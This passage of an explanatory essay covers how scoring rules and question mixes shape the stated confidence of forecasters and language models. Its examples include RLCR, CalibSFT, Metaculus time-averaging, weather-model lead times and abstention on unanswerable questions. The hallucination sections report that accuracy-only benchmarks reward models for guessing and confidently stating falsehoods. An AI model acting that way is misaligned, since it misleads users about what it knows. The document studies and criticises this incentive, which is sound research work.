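Questions became easier when they had more right answers, but both measures of confidence fell. Stated confidence is only 2.5 points too high on average, but it is 15.6 points too high on questions with one right answer and 7.3 points too low on questions with six. If about a third of the questions had one right answer and the rest had six, the average error would be zero.

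When a question has several right answers, agreement between attempts falls because the model alternates between them. For example, Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics. If half the attempts name Perl and half name Reines, every attempt is right but the agreement is only 50%. A developer who tested this measure only on questions with one right answer would find an average error of 3 points and miss the 26-point error on questions with six right answers.

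The benchmark reports macro-averages over its six subject domains. Each domain has 2,000 questions, so average confidence and accuracy are the same as they would be if averaged over all the questions. The two averages can differ only if the domains differ in size, as the LSAT and SAT sets do.

Opposite errors can cancel under either kind of average. To prevent this, an evaluator has to measure the size of each group's error, ignoring its direction, before averaging. For Claude Haiku 3, the error is then 27 points if every question counts equally and 30 points if the two tests count equally.

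### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has no reason to state its confidence honestly. RLCR, a training method by Damani and colleagues, adds a Brier penalty. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)².

If a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability q of being right, its expected reward is q² − (c − q)². This is highest at c = q, where it equals q², so the model also does best to give its most likely answer. With confidence set this way, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 40% chance has 0.16.

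The penalty must not be too large compared with the reward for being right. Suppose a developer doubles it, and the model's best answer to some question has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 30% confidence scores −0.12 on average, while giving an answer that is sure to be wrong with 0% confidence scores 0. Both confidence reports are honest, but the second answer is useless. Replacing the original Brier penalty with a log score also makes the useless answer score higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

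The Brier term also gives easy questions more weight. An answer given with honest confidence q scores q² on average, so raising the chance of a right answer from 90% to 91% adds almost nine times as much to that average as raising it from 10% to 11%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels this extra weight.

### From one difficulty to another

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on maths questions. They then evaluated it on eight maths tests and eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning. RLCR cut the average ECE on the maths tests from 34 points to 14.

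The model's confidence still changed too little with difficulty. Between the tests MATH-500 and MinervaMath, its accuracy fell by 39 points but its average confidence fell by only about 10. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.75, close to the chat models' average on LifeEval, though these two tests differ in more than difficulty. The model was underconfident on MATH-500, 23 points overconfident on MinervaMath, and 52 points overconfident on a set of factual questions called NQOpen.

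Among the maths tests, its ECE was lowest, at 5 points, on unused questions from the same collection as the training set. Training on these questions could make calibration worse on easier ones. On GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, the untrained model had an ECE of 3 points. Two other training methods that reward calibration, CoCA and ReDoubt, raised it to 21 and 16 points respectively. Both trained models got about 95% of the answers right, so overconfidence could account for only about 5 points of each model's ECE, and the rest was underconfidence.

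Wang and colleagues blame the confidence models express before this training. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a model gives a suitably low confidence in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include one. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, the update for each confidence value is proportional in size to how often the model uses it. After RLCR, three values still made up 68% of the model's confidence reports on the maths tests.

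Their selection of training data may have contributed. For RLCR, they discarded every group of eight attempts in which all were right or all were wrong. In the remaining groups, only 85% of attempts are right on a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, and 15% are right on a question that it gets right 5% of the time. On its own, this filter rewards underconfidence on very easy questions and overconfidence on very hard ones. It can't account for an error of 52 points, and Wang and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

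### Teaching a wider range of confidence

Their own remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model learns to imitate examples:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result, which counts as 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong.
3. The researchers draw the same number of examples for each target value.
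4. The model learns to state the target confidence for all these answers, but it learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, its right answers have a target of 60% and its wrong answers a target of 10%. The targets average 20% over all 50 answers, which matches how often the model is right.

Step 3 upsets this by drawing equal numbers of each target value. Wang and colleagues included it because 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, and a model trained on them would learn to use few other values. But each remaining target value belongs to either the right or the wrong answers at one success rate, so equal sampling makes right and wrong answers equally common. This builds a hard-easy effect into the training data, because the average target becomes 35% for questions with a 20% success rate and 65% for questions with an 80% success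 rate.

The table gives the ECE in percentage points at each stage, with the easiest tests first.

| Test | Accuracy after RLCR | Untrained | RLCR only | CalibSFT only | CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% | 3 | 6 | 31 | 3 |
| MATH-500 | 91% | 13 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 48 | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 48% | 48 | 23 | 9 | 12 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 25% | 72 | 56 | 30 | 36 |

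After CalibSFT alone, the model got 95% of GSM8K right but had an ECE of 31 points, at least 25 of which must be underconfidence. Its Brier score was 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% confidence every time. RLCR then repaired the calibration on easy tests, probably because the model was again learning from right and wrong answers in closer to their natural proportions. But on AIME 2026 and WebQuestions, the ECE rose again.

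Training with CalibSFT and then RLCR gave a lower ECE than RLCR alone on all five tests. A smaller model, Gemma4-E2B, showed the same pattern. With RLCR alone, its ECE was 8 points on MATH-500, 30 on MinervaMath and 38 on NQOpen. Adding CalibSFT lowered these to 5, 13 and 23.

Difficulty only partly explains such differences between tests. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B got 48% right on both AIME 2026 and MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts. Its ECE was 23 points on the maths test and 15 on the factual one, even though it had trained only on maths.

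Wang and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples directly, by running CalibSFT with and without the balancing in step 3. On new maths questions, the balanced version had a better ECE (14.2 points against 16.4) but a worse Brier score (0.173 against 0.166). The unbalanced version gave 76% of its answers either the highest or the lowest confidence, against 14% for the balanced version.

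They made this comparison before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the wider range of confidence is what helped RLCR afterwards. They also didn't vary the share of hard questions during reinforcement learning. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on mostly easy questions and another on mostly hard ones, then compare their confidence on both kinds.

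## What do short and long questions teach?

Questions also differ in horizon, the time between a forecast and when its question resolves. A forecasting site has to decide whether a year-long question should count for more than a week-long one. Developers face the same decision when they choose which questions to train a model on and how many forecasts to score for each.

### How days become weights

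Suppose a tournament has two questions, one open for 7 days and one for 365, and everyone has a forecast standing every day. The organiser could average a forecaster's daily scores within each question and then average the two results, which gives each question half the weight. Or the organiser could pool all 372 daily scores into one average, which gives the long question about 52 times the weight of the short one. Two invented forecasters have these mean daily Brier scores.

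| | One-week question | One-year question | Average by question | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.198 |
| Forecaster B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.151 |

A wins if every question has equal weight, and B wins if every day has equal weight. The organiser can fix either set of weights in advance, so the honest forecast is optimal every day under both.

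The two schemes differ in how much they reward a quick update. Suppose news arrives that should move a forecast from 50% to 90%. Each day of delay adds 0.4² = 0.16 to that day's expected penalty. If the organiser averages by question, one day carries 1/14 of the short question's weight but only 1/730 of the long one's, so a day's delay adds 0.011 to the penalty on the short question and 0.0002 on the long one. If the organiser pools the days, a day's delay adds 0.0004 on either question.

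Research done before the first forecast can also improve the score on every later day. If an hour of research would improve the daily score by the same amount throughout a question's life, averaging by question makes that hour equally valuable on both questions, while pooling makes it 52 times as valuable on the long one. Both schemes weight all days within a question equally, so the first month of a year-long question counts as much as the last.

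### Time-averaging at Metaculus

Metaculus gives a forecaster one score per question, averaged over the time the question is open. In an example from its scoring FAQ, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster skips the first day, predicts 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps the 70% forecast on the fourth, and predicts 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

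The skipped day scores 0, the same as a forecast of 50%. Skipping it helped this forecaster, who would have lost another 32 points by saying 40% a day earlier. But someone who believes 40% expects to gain about 3 points from saying so, because they think No is more likely. Anyone whose belief isn't exactly 50% can expect to score higher by starting early.

In an essay on its scoring system, Metaculus explains that it averages scores over time to reward updating, since it wants to give the public accurate forecasts in real time. It also acknowledges that forecasters with good judgement but little time can get poor scores because they didn't keep up with the news.

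One proposal in the essay was to rank people by their forecast 10% of the way through a question, or about 36 days into a year-long one. Another was to use their last forecast before the site reveals the crowd's prediction. Metaculus now calculates "spot" scores of the second kind. A spot score depends less on how much free time a forecaster has, but it gives them no reason to update after the chosen moment.

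Metaculus also groups questions by duration for its annual and longer-term medals. Its *Medals FAQ* lists calendar periods of 1, 2, 5 and 10 years. Each question goes into the shortest period that contains both its opening and scheduled closing dates, and stays there even if it closes early. According to the FAQ, the periods let newcomers and veterans start level on 1 January and make it easier to separate short-term from long-term skill.

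The grouping keeps many short questions from outweighing a few five-year ones in the same ranking, but it is coarse. The one-year group can give equal weight to a one-week question and an eleven-month question. A three-month question that starts in November has to go into a longer group because it crosses New Year.

Metaculus changed another time weight in 2024. Its Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, and the old medal ranking used a plain average of these scores. Suppose someone averaged +20 on 40 questions that they forecast from start to finish, then joined another question halfway through and was 20 points better than the others until it closed. Their time-averaged score on the new question was +10, so their overall average fell to 19.8. The site now adds up the fraction of each question's duration that the forecaster covered, here 40.5 in total,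 and divides the total score by that sum, so the average stays at 20. This removes a reason to avoid questions that are already open, but it weakens the reward for starting early.

### Giving late forecasts more weight

Forecasting usually gets easier as a question nears its end, because more evidence is available. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that a late error is therefore stronger evidence of poor foresight than an early one. They propose a time-weighted Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

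Σ wₜ(pₜ − y)² / Σ wₜ.

Here pₜ is the forecast on day t, and the weight wₜ rises each day. A day without a forecast gets the score of a 50% forecast, which is 0.25 on the scale used here. They recommend the linear version, wₜ = t, which gives the second half of a 100-day question about 75% of the weight.

Suppose an event happens at the end of those 100 days. One forecaster said 40% for the first half and 90% for the second, while another said 90% and then 40%. Both score 0.185 with equal weights, but with linear weights the forecaster who improved scores 0.098 and the other 0.272.

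The score is strictly proper only if the organiser fixes both the weights and the question's length in advance. Linear weights worsen the bias that comes from averaging only over the days a question was open. They raise the best early report from 46% to 63% in the earlier example, where an event has a 30% chance of happening on day 50 of 100.

Schuler and colleagues also tried weights that rise with the square root of time, jump halfway through, or grow exponentially. The exponential version puts 63% of the weight on the last day and 95% on the last three, so it is close to scoring only the final forecast.

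One objection is that people often have to act early, when a good forecast is most useful. Schuler and colleagues reply that early accuracy helps decision-makers consistently only if it comes from skill, and that lucky forecasters will eventually be unlucky. This supports scoring many questions but doesn't show that late accuracy is worth more. An organiser who needs early warnings could use weights that fall over time, and the score would be just as proper.

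They tested the scores in a simulation of 200 forecasters answering 10 questions over 90 days, with 1,000 runs in each of 16 conditions. Because they knew each simulated forecaster's true skill, they could check how closely each score tracked it. The ordinary Brier score, averaged only over the days after a person's first forecast, did worst. The scores that took account of a late start performed similarly on average, but the linear, square-root and halfway-jump versions were more consistent.

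This advantage depended on the main simulation's assumption that skilled forecasters tend to start earlier, which made a late start evidence of low skill. When Schuler and colleagues removed the correlations between skill and the forecasters' other traits, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage.

They then applied the scores to 9,694 people who forecast 498 geopolitical questions in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The ordinary Brier score gave noticeably different results from the others. But a score that weighted every day equally and filled in missing days with 50% agreed almost perfectly with the linear version. Most of the difference therefore came from counting the missing days rather than from the rising weights.

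The results for teams of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in earlier seasons, fit this explanation. Lower scores are better, and the estimated effect of being on such a team was −0.56 on the ordinary score, −0.78 with missing days filled in, and −0.85 with linear weights as well. Filling in missing days accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the first and last estimates. Schuler and colleagues take the larger effect as evidence that the linear score is better at identifying foresight. The larger effect could also partly reflect how much time superforecasters had to spend on the tournament.

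The choice of score also affected which interventions seemed to help. Training in probability and working in a team were associated with slightly better ordinary Brier scores, but not with better scores when late starts were counted. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training sessions and team meetings may have delayed people's forecasts.

### Why training sets favour quick questions

A developer who trains a language model on real events usually wants events that happened after the model's original training data ends, so that it can't have memorised the outcomes. The events must also have resolved before the new training starts. Ye and colleagues used a model released on 28 July 2025, with forecast dates from 1 August 2025 to 28 February 2026, a window of about 210 days.

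A question that lasts d days fits into a 210-day window only if it opens in the first 210 − d days. If people open new questions at a steady rate, the number of d-day questions that fit is therefore proportional to 210 − d.

| Length of question | Share that fits into 210 days |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 97% |
| 90 days | 57% |
| 180 days | 14% |
| 1 year | 0% |

Even a developer who uses every eligible question gives long questions a low implicit weight. The developer can widen the window only by starting from an older model or waiting longer. Adding long questions that resolved early would be worse because, as explained earlier, the event happened in most of them.

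Short questions also have different base rates from long ones. An event with a 1% chance of happening each week has a 41% chance of happening within a year and a 93% chance within five. If a forecaster ignored the deadline and gave the same probability to one-week and one-year questions about such events, the best probability to give would be 21% if the two kinds had equal weight, and 40% if the one-year questions counted 52 times as much.

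Language models can read the deadline, so they can avoid this mistake. But a model trained only on short questions gets no feedback on how well it extrapolates a weekly risk to a year or a decade.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

How long a question runs is a poor guide to whether it is harder than another question. The blogger niplav found almost no correlation between a question's duration and the accuracy of its forecasts, with coefficients of −0.01 on Metaculus and −0.05 on PredictionBook. On the same question, though, forecasts made closer to resolution were generally more accurate. People probably choose different kinds of events for long questions, which could hide the effect of time. An organiser who gives long questions extra weight for being harder may therefore be wrong about many of them.

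Evidence on forecasts made several years ahead is scarce. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only 8 questions that could be scored five years before they resolved. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would need to forecast 70% on about 84 independent questions before the gap between 60% and 70% reached two standard errors.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the most direct attempt to link short-range and long-range forecasting. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about risks up to 2100. By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

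The correlations between participants' accuracy on those 38 questions and their views about the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So nobody can yet use the short-range results to decide between the optimists and the pessimists. The result doesn't show that short-range skill fails to carry over, because the long-range questions have no outcomes to check.

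On the short questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change can work well over a few years but badly over several decades, so a good score on such questions may be weak evidence of long-range skill.

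The results were different for fast-moving subjects such as AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI systems actually made on four benchmarks, while the experts gave it 24.6%. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so a single average over short questions hid a difference that could matter greatly for forecasts about AI.

The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. The institute plans to use them to test whether people who were accurate over the first few years are also accurate over five to eight years.

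### Training on several dates per event

A developer can get more training from each resolved event by asking the model for forecasts on several dates before the outcome. Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air with their training method, ALPHABET, and the same 1,028 Polymarket events as in their GRPO experiments. One run used 3,965 combinations of event and date. The comparison run used one date per event, with a third of the dates early in the event's schedule, a third in the middle and a third late. Both runs used the same amount of computation per update.

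| | Accuracy, Polymarket | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| One date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |

These Brier scores again run from 0 to 2. Using several dates improved the score by 0.042 more than using one date did on the Polymarket events, but by only 0.012 more on FutureX. The benefit on Polymarket was largest on dates far from the outcome.

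| Time before the outcome | Improvement in Brier score over one-date training |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

This pattern may arise partly because early forecasts have more room to improve. The test events came from a three-month period, so "more than 14 days" means weeks or a few months. The experiment provides no evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

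All the dates for an event share one outcome. Honest forecasts are still optimal, as with any correlated questions, but extra dates provide less information than extra events would. If an event with a 30% chance happens, the outcome pushes the model's forecasts up on every date. If each event has four dates and the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.5, the four scores provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

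The comparison also changed how much each event counted. The multi-date run treated each combination of event and date as a separate training item, like the organiser who pools all the days, so an event with eight dates had eight times the weight of an event with one. In the single-date run, every event had the same weight. Longer events probably had more dates. If so, the multi-date run gave them more weight as well as showing the model more stages of each event.

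A run with 3,965 different events and one date for each would show how well extra dates substitute for extra events. Ye and colleagues did not have that many events in their training set, which is the practical reason for using the same event with more than one date.

Training on several dates also doesn't necessarily teach a model to update. In the best run, the model started from scratch on every date, without access to its earlier forecasts. Another version carried notes from one date to the next and did slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.630 against 0.626. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each date had its own reward, so the model got no direct credit for notes that helped it later.

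The best model seems to have learned mostly how to turn evidence into probabilities. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained model and the untrained one the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Articles found by the trained model improved the Brier scores of four models by only 0.011 to 0.016.

### Lead times in weather models

Weather forecasters, who call the horizon the lead time, have far more outcomes to learn from. Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (2022) describes a model that predicts the weather six hours ahead from the two most recent states of the atmosphere. The model then treats its own prediction as the latest state and predicts another six hours, repeating this until it has a ten-day forecast after forty steps.

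The developers trained the full model on sequences of up to 12 steps, or three days. Versions trained on fewer steps were more accurate at short lead times but less accurate at long ones. The developers suggested combining several models, each suited to a different range of lead times.

GraphCast is a pooled forecaster because the same parameters produce every step. Its inputs include the time of day and the time of year but not the lead time, so nothing directly indicates whether the model is taking the first step from real observations or the thirtieth from its own predictions. Changing the number of forecast steps used in training changes which errors the model has to reduce most.

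A plain average over steps gives late steps more influence because their errors are larger. According to *FlowCast-ODE* (2025), the expected squared error grows almost in proportion to the lead time. If the growth were exactly proportional, the last of 12 steps would contribute 12 times as much to the total loss as the first, and the last six steps would contribute 73% of the total. *FlowCast-ODE*, which makes hourly forecasts, scales the loss at each lead time to offset this growth.

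Other developers leave the implicit weight in place. *AICON* (2026) describes an operational global model whose loss is the plain average over steps. Its developers weighted variables and heights so that each would contribute a similar amount at the start of training, but did not do the same for lead times.

Later models show much the same trade-off as GraphCast. In *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025), training on more steps reduced the error at long lead times but slightly increased it at 6 hours and, with enough steps, at 24 hours too. Extending the training to 48 hours brought no further overall gain.

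The best number of steps can also depend on what the model is forecasting. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) compared training on one to six steps of six hours each. Three steps gave the best overall score for wind and five for temperature, while forecasts of rain and air pressure kept improving up to six.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that the ranking of weather models changes with lead time, and that the changes follow differences in training more closely than differences in architecture. For example, Pangu and FengWu have broadly similar designs, but FengWu's six-hour steps help it at short range, while its forecasts become physically unrealistic at long range. These models differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of loss weights.

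Developers have found ways to reduce the compromise. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026), which corrects rain forecasts for Switzerland, trains on short lead times first, then longer ones, then all of them together at a lower learning rate. *HRRRCast* (2025), a regional model, trains on several lead times and receives the lead time as an input, so it can learn a different correction for each.

The lead-time input may also help explain why ALPHABET improved at every horizon while GraphCast improved at some lead times but got worse at others. ALPHABET's model receives the current date and the question's terms, so it can treat a forecast made a month ahead differently from one made the day before. The extra dates also gave it new evidence at each horizon, whereas adding steps to a weather model's training mostly changes how much each lead time counts.

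## What does the share of rare and unanswerable questions do to honesty?

Most of the forecasters so far have stated probabilities. A language model that answers factual questions usually either gives an answer without a probability or abstains. If it abstains too rarely, it confidently states falsehoods, which AI researchers call hallucination, but too much abstaining withholds answers that would have been right. The balance it learns depends on how its scores count wrong answers and abstentions, and on how many of the questions it could learn to answer.

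### Facts that appear only once

Some hallucination starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that some hallucination starts there even if the text contains no errors.

Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them into valid and false ones. In the sorting task, half the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can do the sorting. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem is

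error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration, as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the 1/E threshold and how often such statements occur in real text.

Suppose the model rejects many valid statements because it gives each a tiny probability. Together, those statements still make up a good part of real text, so a calibrated model has to put just as much total probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that probability, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

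Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing that counts the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, roughly 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives birthdays for these people as often as they appear in real text, and is nearly always wrong, so it should hallucinate on about 20% of birthdays.

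The exact bound is slightly lower. If s is the share of training examples that appear once and N is the number of examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With s = 20%, E = 364 and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error rate is close to s, so the bound can't be improved much.

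Pretraining uses the log score, which rewards honest probabilities. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 makes the best possible forecast of an unknown birthday. It hallucinates when it picks one of those dates and states it as a fact. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the text does.

The bound explains why models rarely get country capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data, but not why they invent references to books and articles, which usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models store this kind of information poorly.

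### Why guessing pays

Developers could teach models to abstain during training after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual test scores discourage abstaining. Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever q is above 0. For example, a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

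OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate by 2 percentage points but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If the score deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score higher.

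These models may also differ in what they know. Kalai and colleagues separated knowledge from willingness to guess by rerunning SimpleQA with an instruction that only right answers would earn credit. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. With it, the model answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. This put it ahead of o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

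Kalai and colleagues then checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score below an answer with factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that doesn't measure how often a model answers wrongly. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

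The proof applies to a model optimized only for accuracy, so it doesn't show how strongly benchmarks influence the models developers build. Developers evidently consider more than accuracy, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor.

### A few strict tests among many lenient ones

OpenAI argues that adding a good hallucination test does little while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose a share m of the total weight belongs to tests that subtract L points for a wrong answer, and the other tests subtract nothing. A right answer always earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model can't tell the tests apart and has probability q of being right on either kind, a guess earns on average

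q − mL(1 − q).

This is positive when

q > mL/(1 + mL).

With L = 3, the point at which guessing starts to pay is as follows.

| Weight on tests with the penalty | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 75% |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from any developer's tests. Under them, a model trained on the second mixture would give answers to which it assigns a 30% chance of being right, although the strict tests alone would require 75%.

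The threshold depends only on mL, the strict tests' share of the weight multiplied by their penalty for a wrong answer. If the strict tests carried a tenth of the weight, they would have to subtract 30 points for each wrong answer to bring the threshold back up to 75%. That would backfire if the model learned to recognise the strict tests, because it would then answer on them only when its confidence was at least 97%, and guess on all the other tests.

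### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question. The rule might deduct 3 points for a wrong answer, or give an abstention 75% of the credit for a right answer. Under both rules, the model should answer if it is more than 75% sure. The rules are equivalent because, if a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −3 when t = 0.75.

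Once each question states its penalty, the model can distinguish the tests, and the mixture of tests no longer changes its best answer. The forecaster can again answer each question separately, which is one of the conditions from the second section.

Using many thresholds also tests more than one level of confidence. Suppose t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a model answers whenever t is below its confidence c. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score over all thresholds is

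cz + (1 − c²)/2 = ½ + ½[z − (c − z)²].

The expression in square brackets is the RLCR reward from the section on difficulty. So a full range of open rubrics rewards honest confidence just as RLCR does, but through the choice to answer or abstain.

In a case study, Kalai and colleagues asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows scores out of 100 without and with the method.

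| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | Accuracy, told to guess | Wrong answers cost 1, not stated | Wrong answers cost 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The method lowers every model's accuracy on ordinary questions, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it, but it improves every score with open rubrics.

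The fourth column shows that a penalty makes the method worthwhile even if nobody tells the model about it. Stating the penalty mainly helps models without the method, such as Grok 4, whose score rises from 2 to 22. The gains in the "told to guess" column come from a different procedure, in which the model chooses the better of its two answers because abstaining would be pointless.

The models also responded only partly to the stated stakes. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but when a wrong answer cost 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores without the method, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and one set of questions. They did not train any models with open rubrics, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

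They also acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still need a default for users who don't state one. If most of the remaining tests count only accuracy, that default could be to guess.

### Training only on solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, give more direct evidence that the mix of questions changes how often models abstain. They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on maths problems from a collection of about 40,000. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

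When all the training problems had solutions, the models abstained far less often on unanswerable questions. On one set of maths problems with missing or contradictory information, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and in some cases the rate fell by more than 80%. Guessing had sometimes earned a reward in training, but abstaining never had.

Shi and colleagues then replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions. They had another model, o3-mini, remove a key fact, make a condition ambiguous or introduce a contradiction. Two of the researchers checked 300 of these changes and found about 87% correct. The model being trained earned 1 point for solving a solvable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

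The table shows results after training on solvable problems alone and after training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable. SUM is the researchers' set of unanswerable maths problems, SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, and the last two columns are ordinary maths tests.

| Model | Abstains, SUM | Abstains, SelfAware | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
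| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

Training with unanswerable problems made the three larger models abstain more often than they had before training, when they usually tried to answer such questions. The smallest model barely changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Most losses in accuracy were 5 points or less. The largest were on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, though Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs.

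The share of unanswerable problems works like the prior in the second section. Suppose a model can't distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones. If a share u of the problems are unanswerable and the model solves a share s of the others, answering scores (1 − u)s on average and abstaining scores u. Abstaining scores higher when s is below u/(1 − u).

| Unanswerable problems | Abstain if the success rate on solvable problems is below |
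|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

Real models can often detect a missing fact, so they don't abstain on everything when half the training problems are unanswerable. But three of the four models lost accuracy at that share. Average accuracy on the solvable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on an inflated share of unanswerable problems makes a model overestimate how common they are, as rebalancing does with rare diseases.

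If a problem is solvable but too hard for the model, this reward gives "I don't know" a 0, the same as a wrong answer. A model that is sure a problem has a solution should therefore still guess. The training rewards the model for recognizing that a question has no answer, but not for admitting that it doesn't know an answer that exists.

Shi and colleagues interpret the SelfAware results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That may be partly right, but all five of their tests with answerable questions were in maths, so they would not have detected a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question. Such a model would have scored 100% on SelfAware.

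### Questions about things that don't exist

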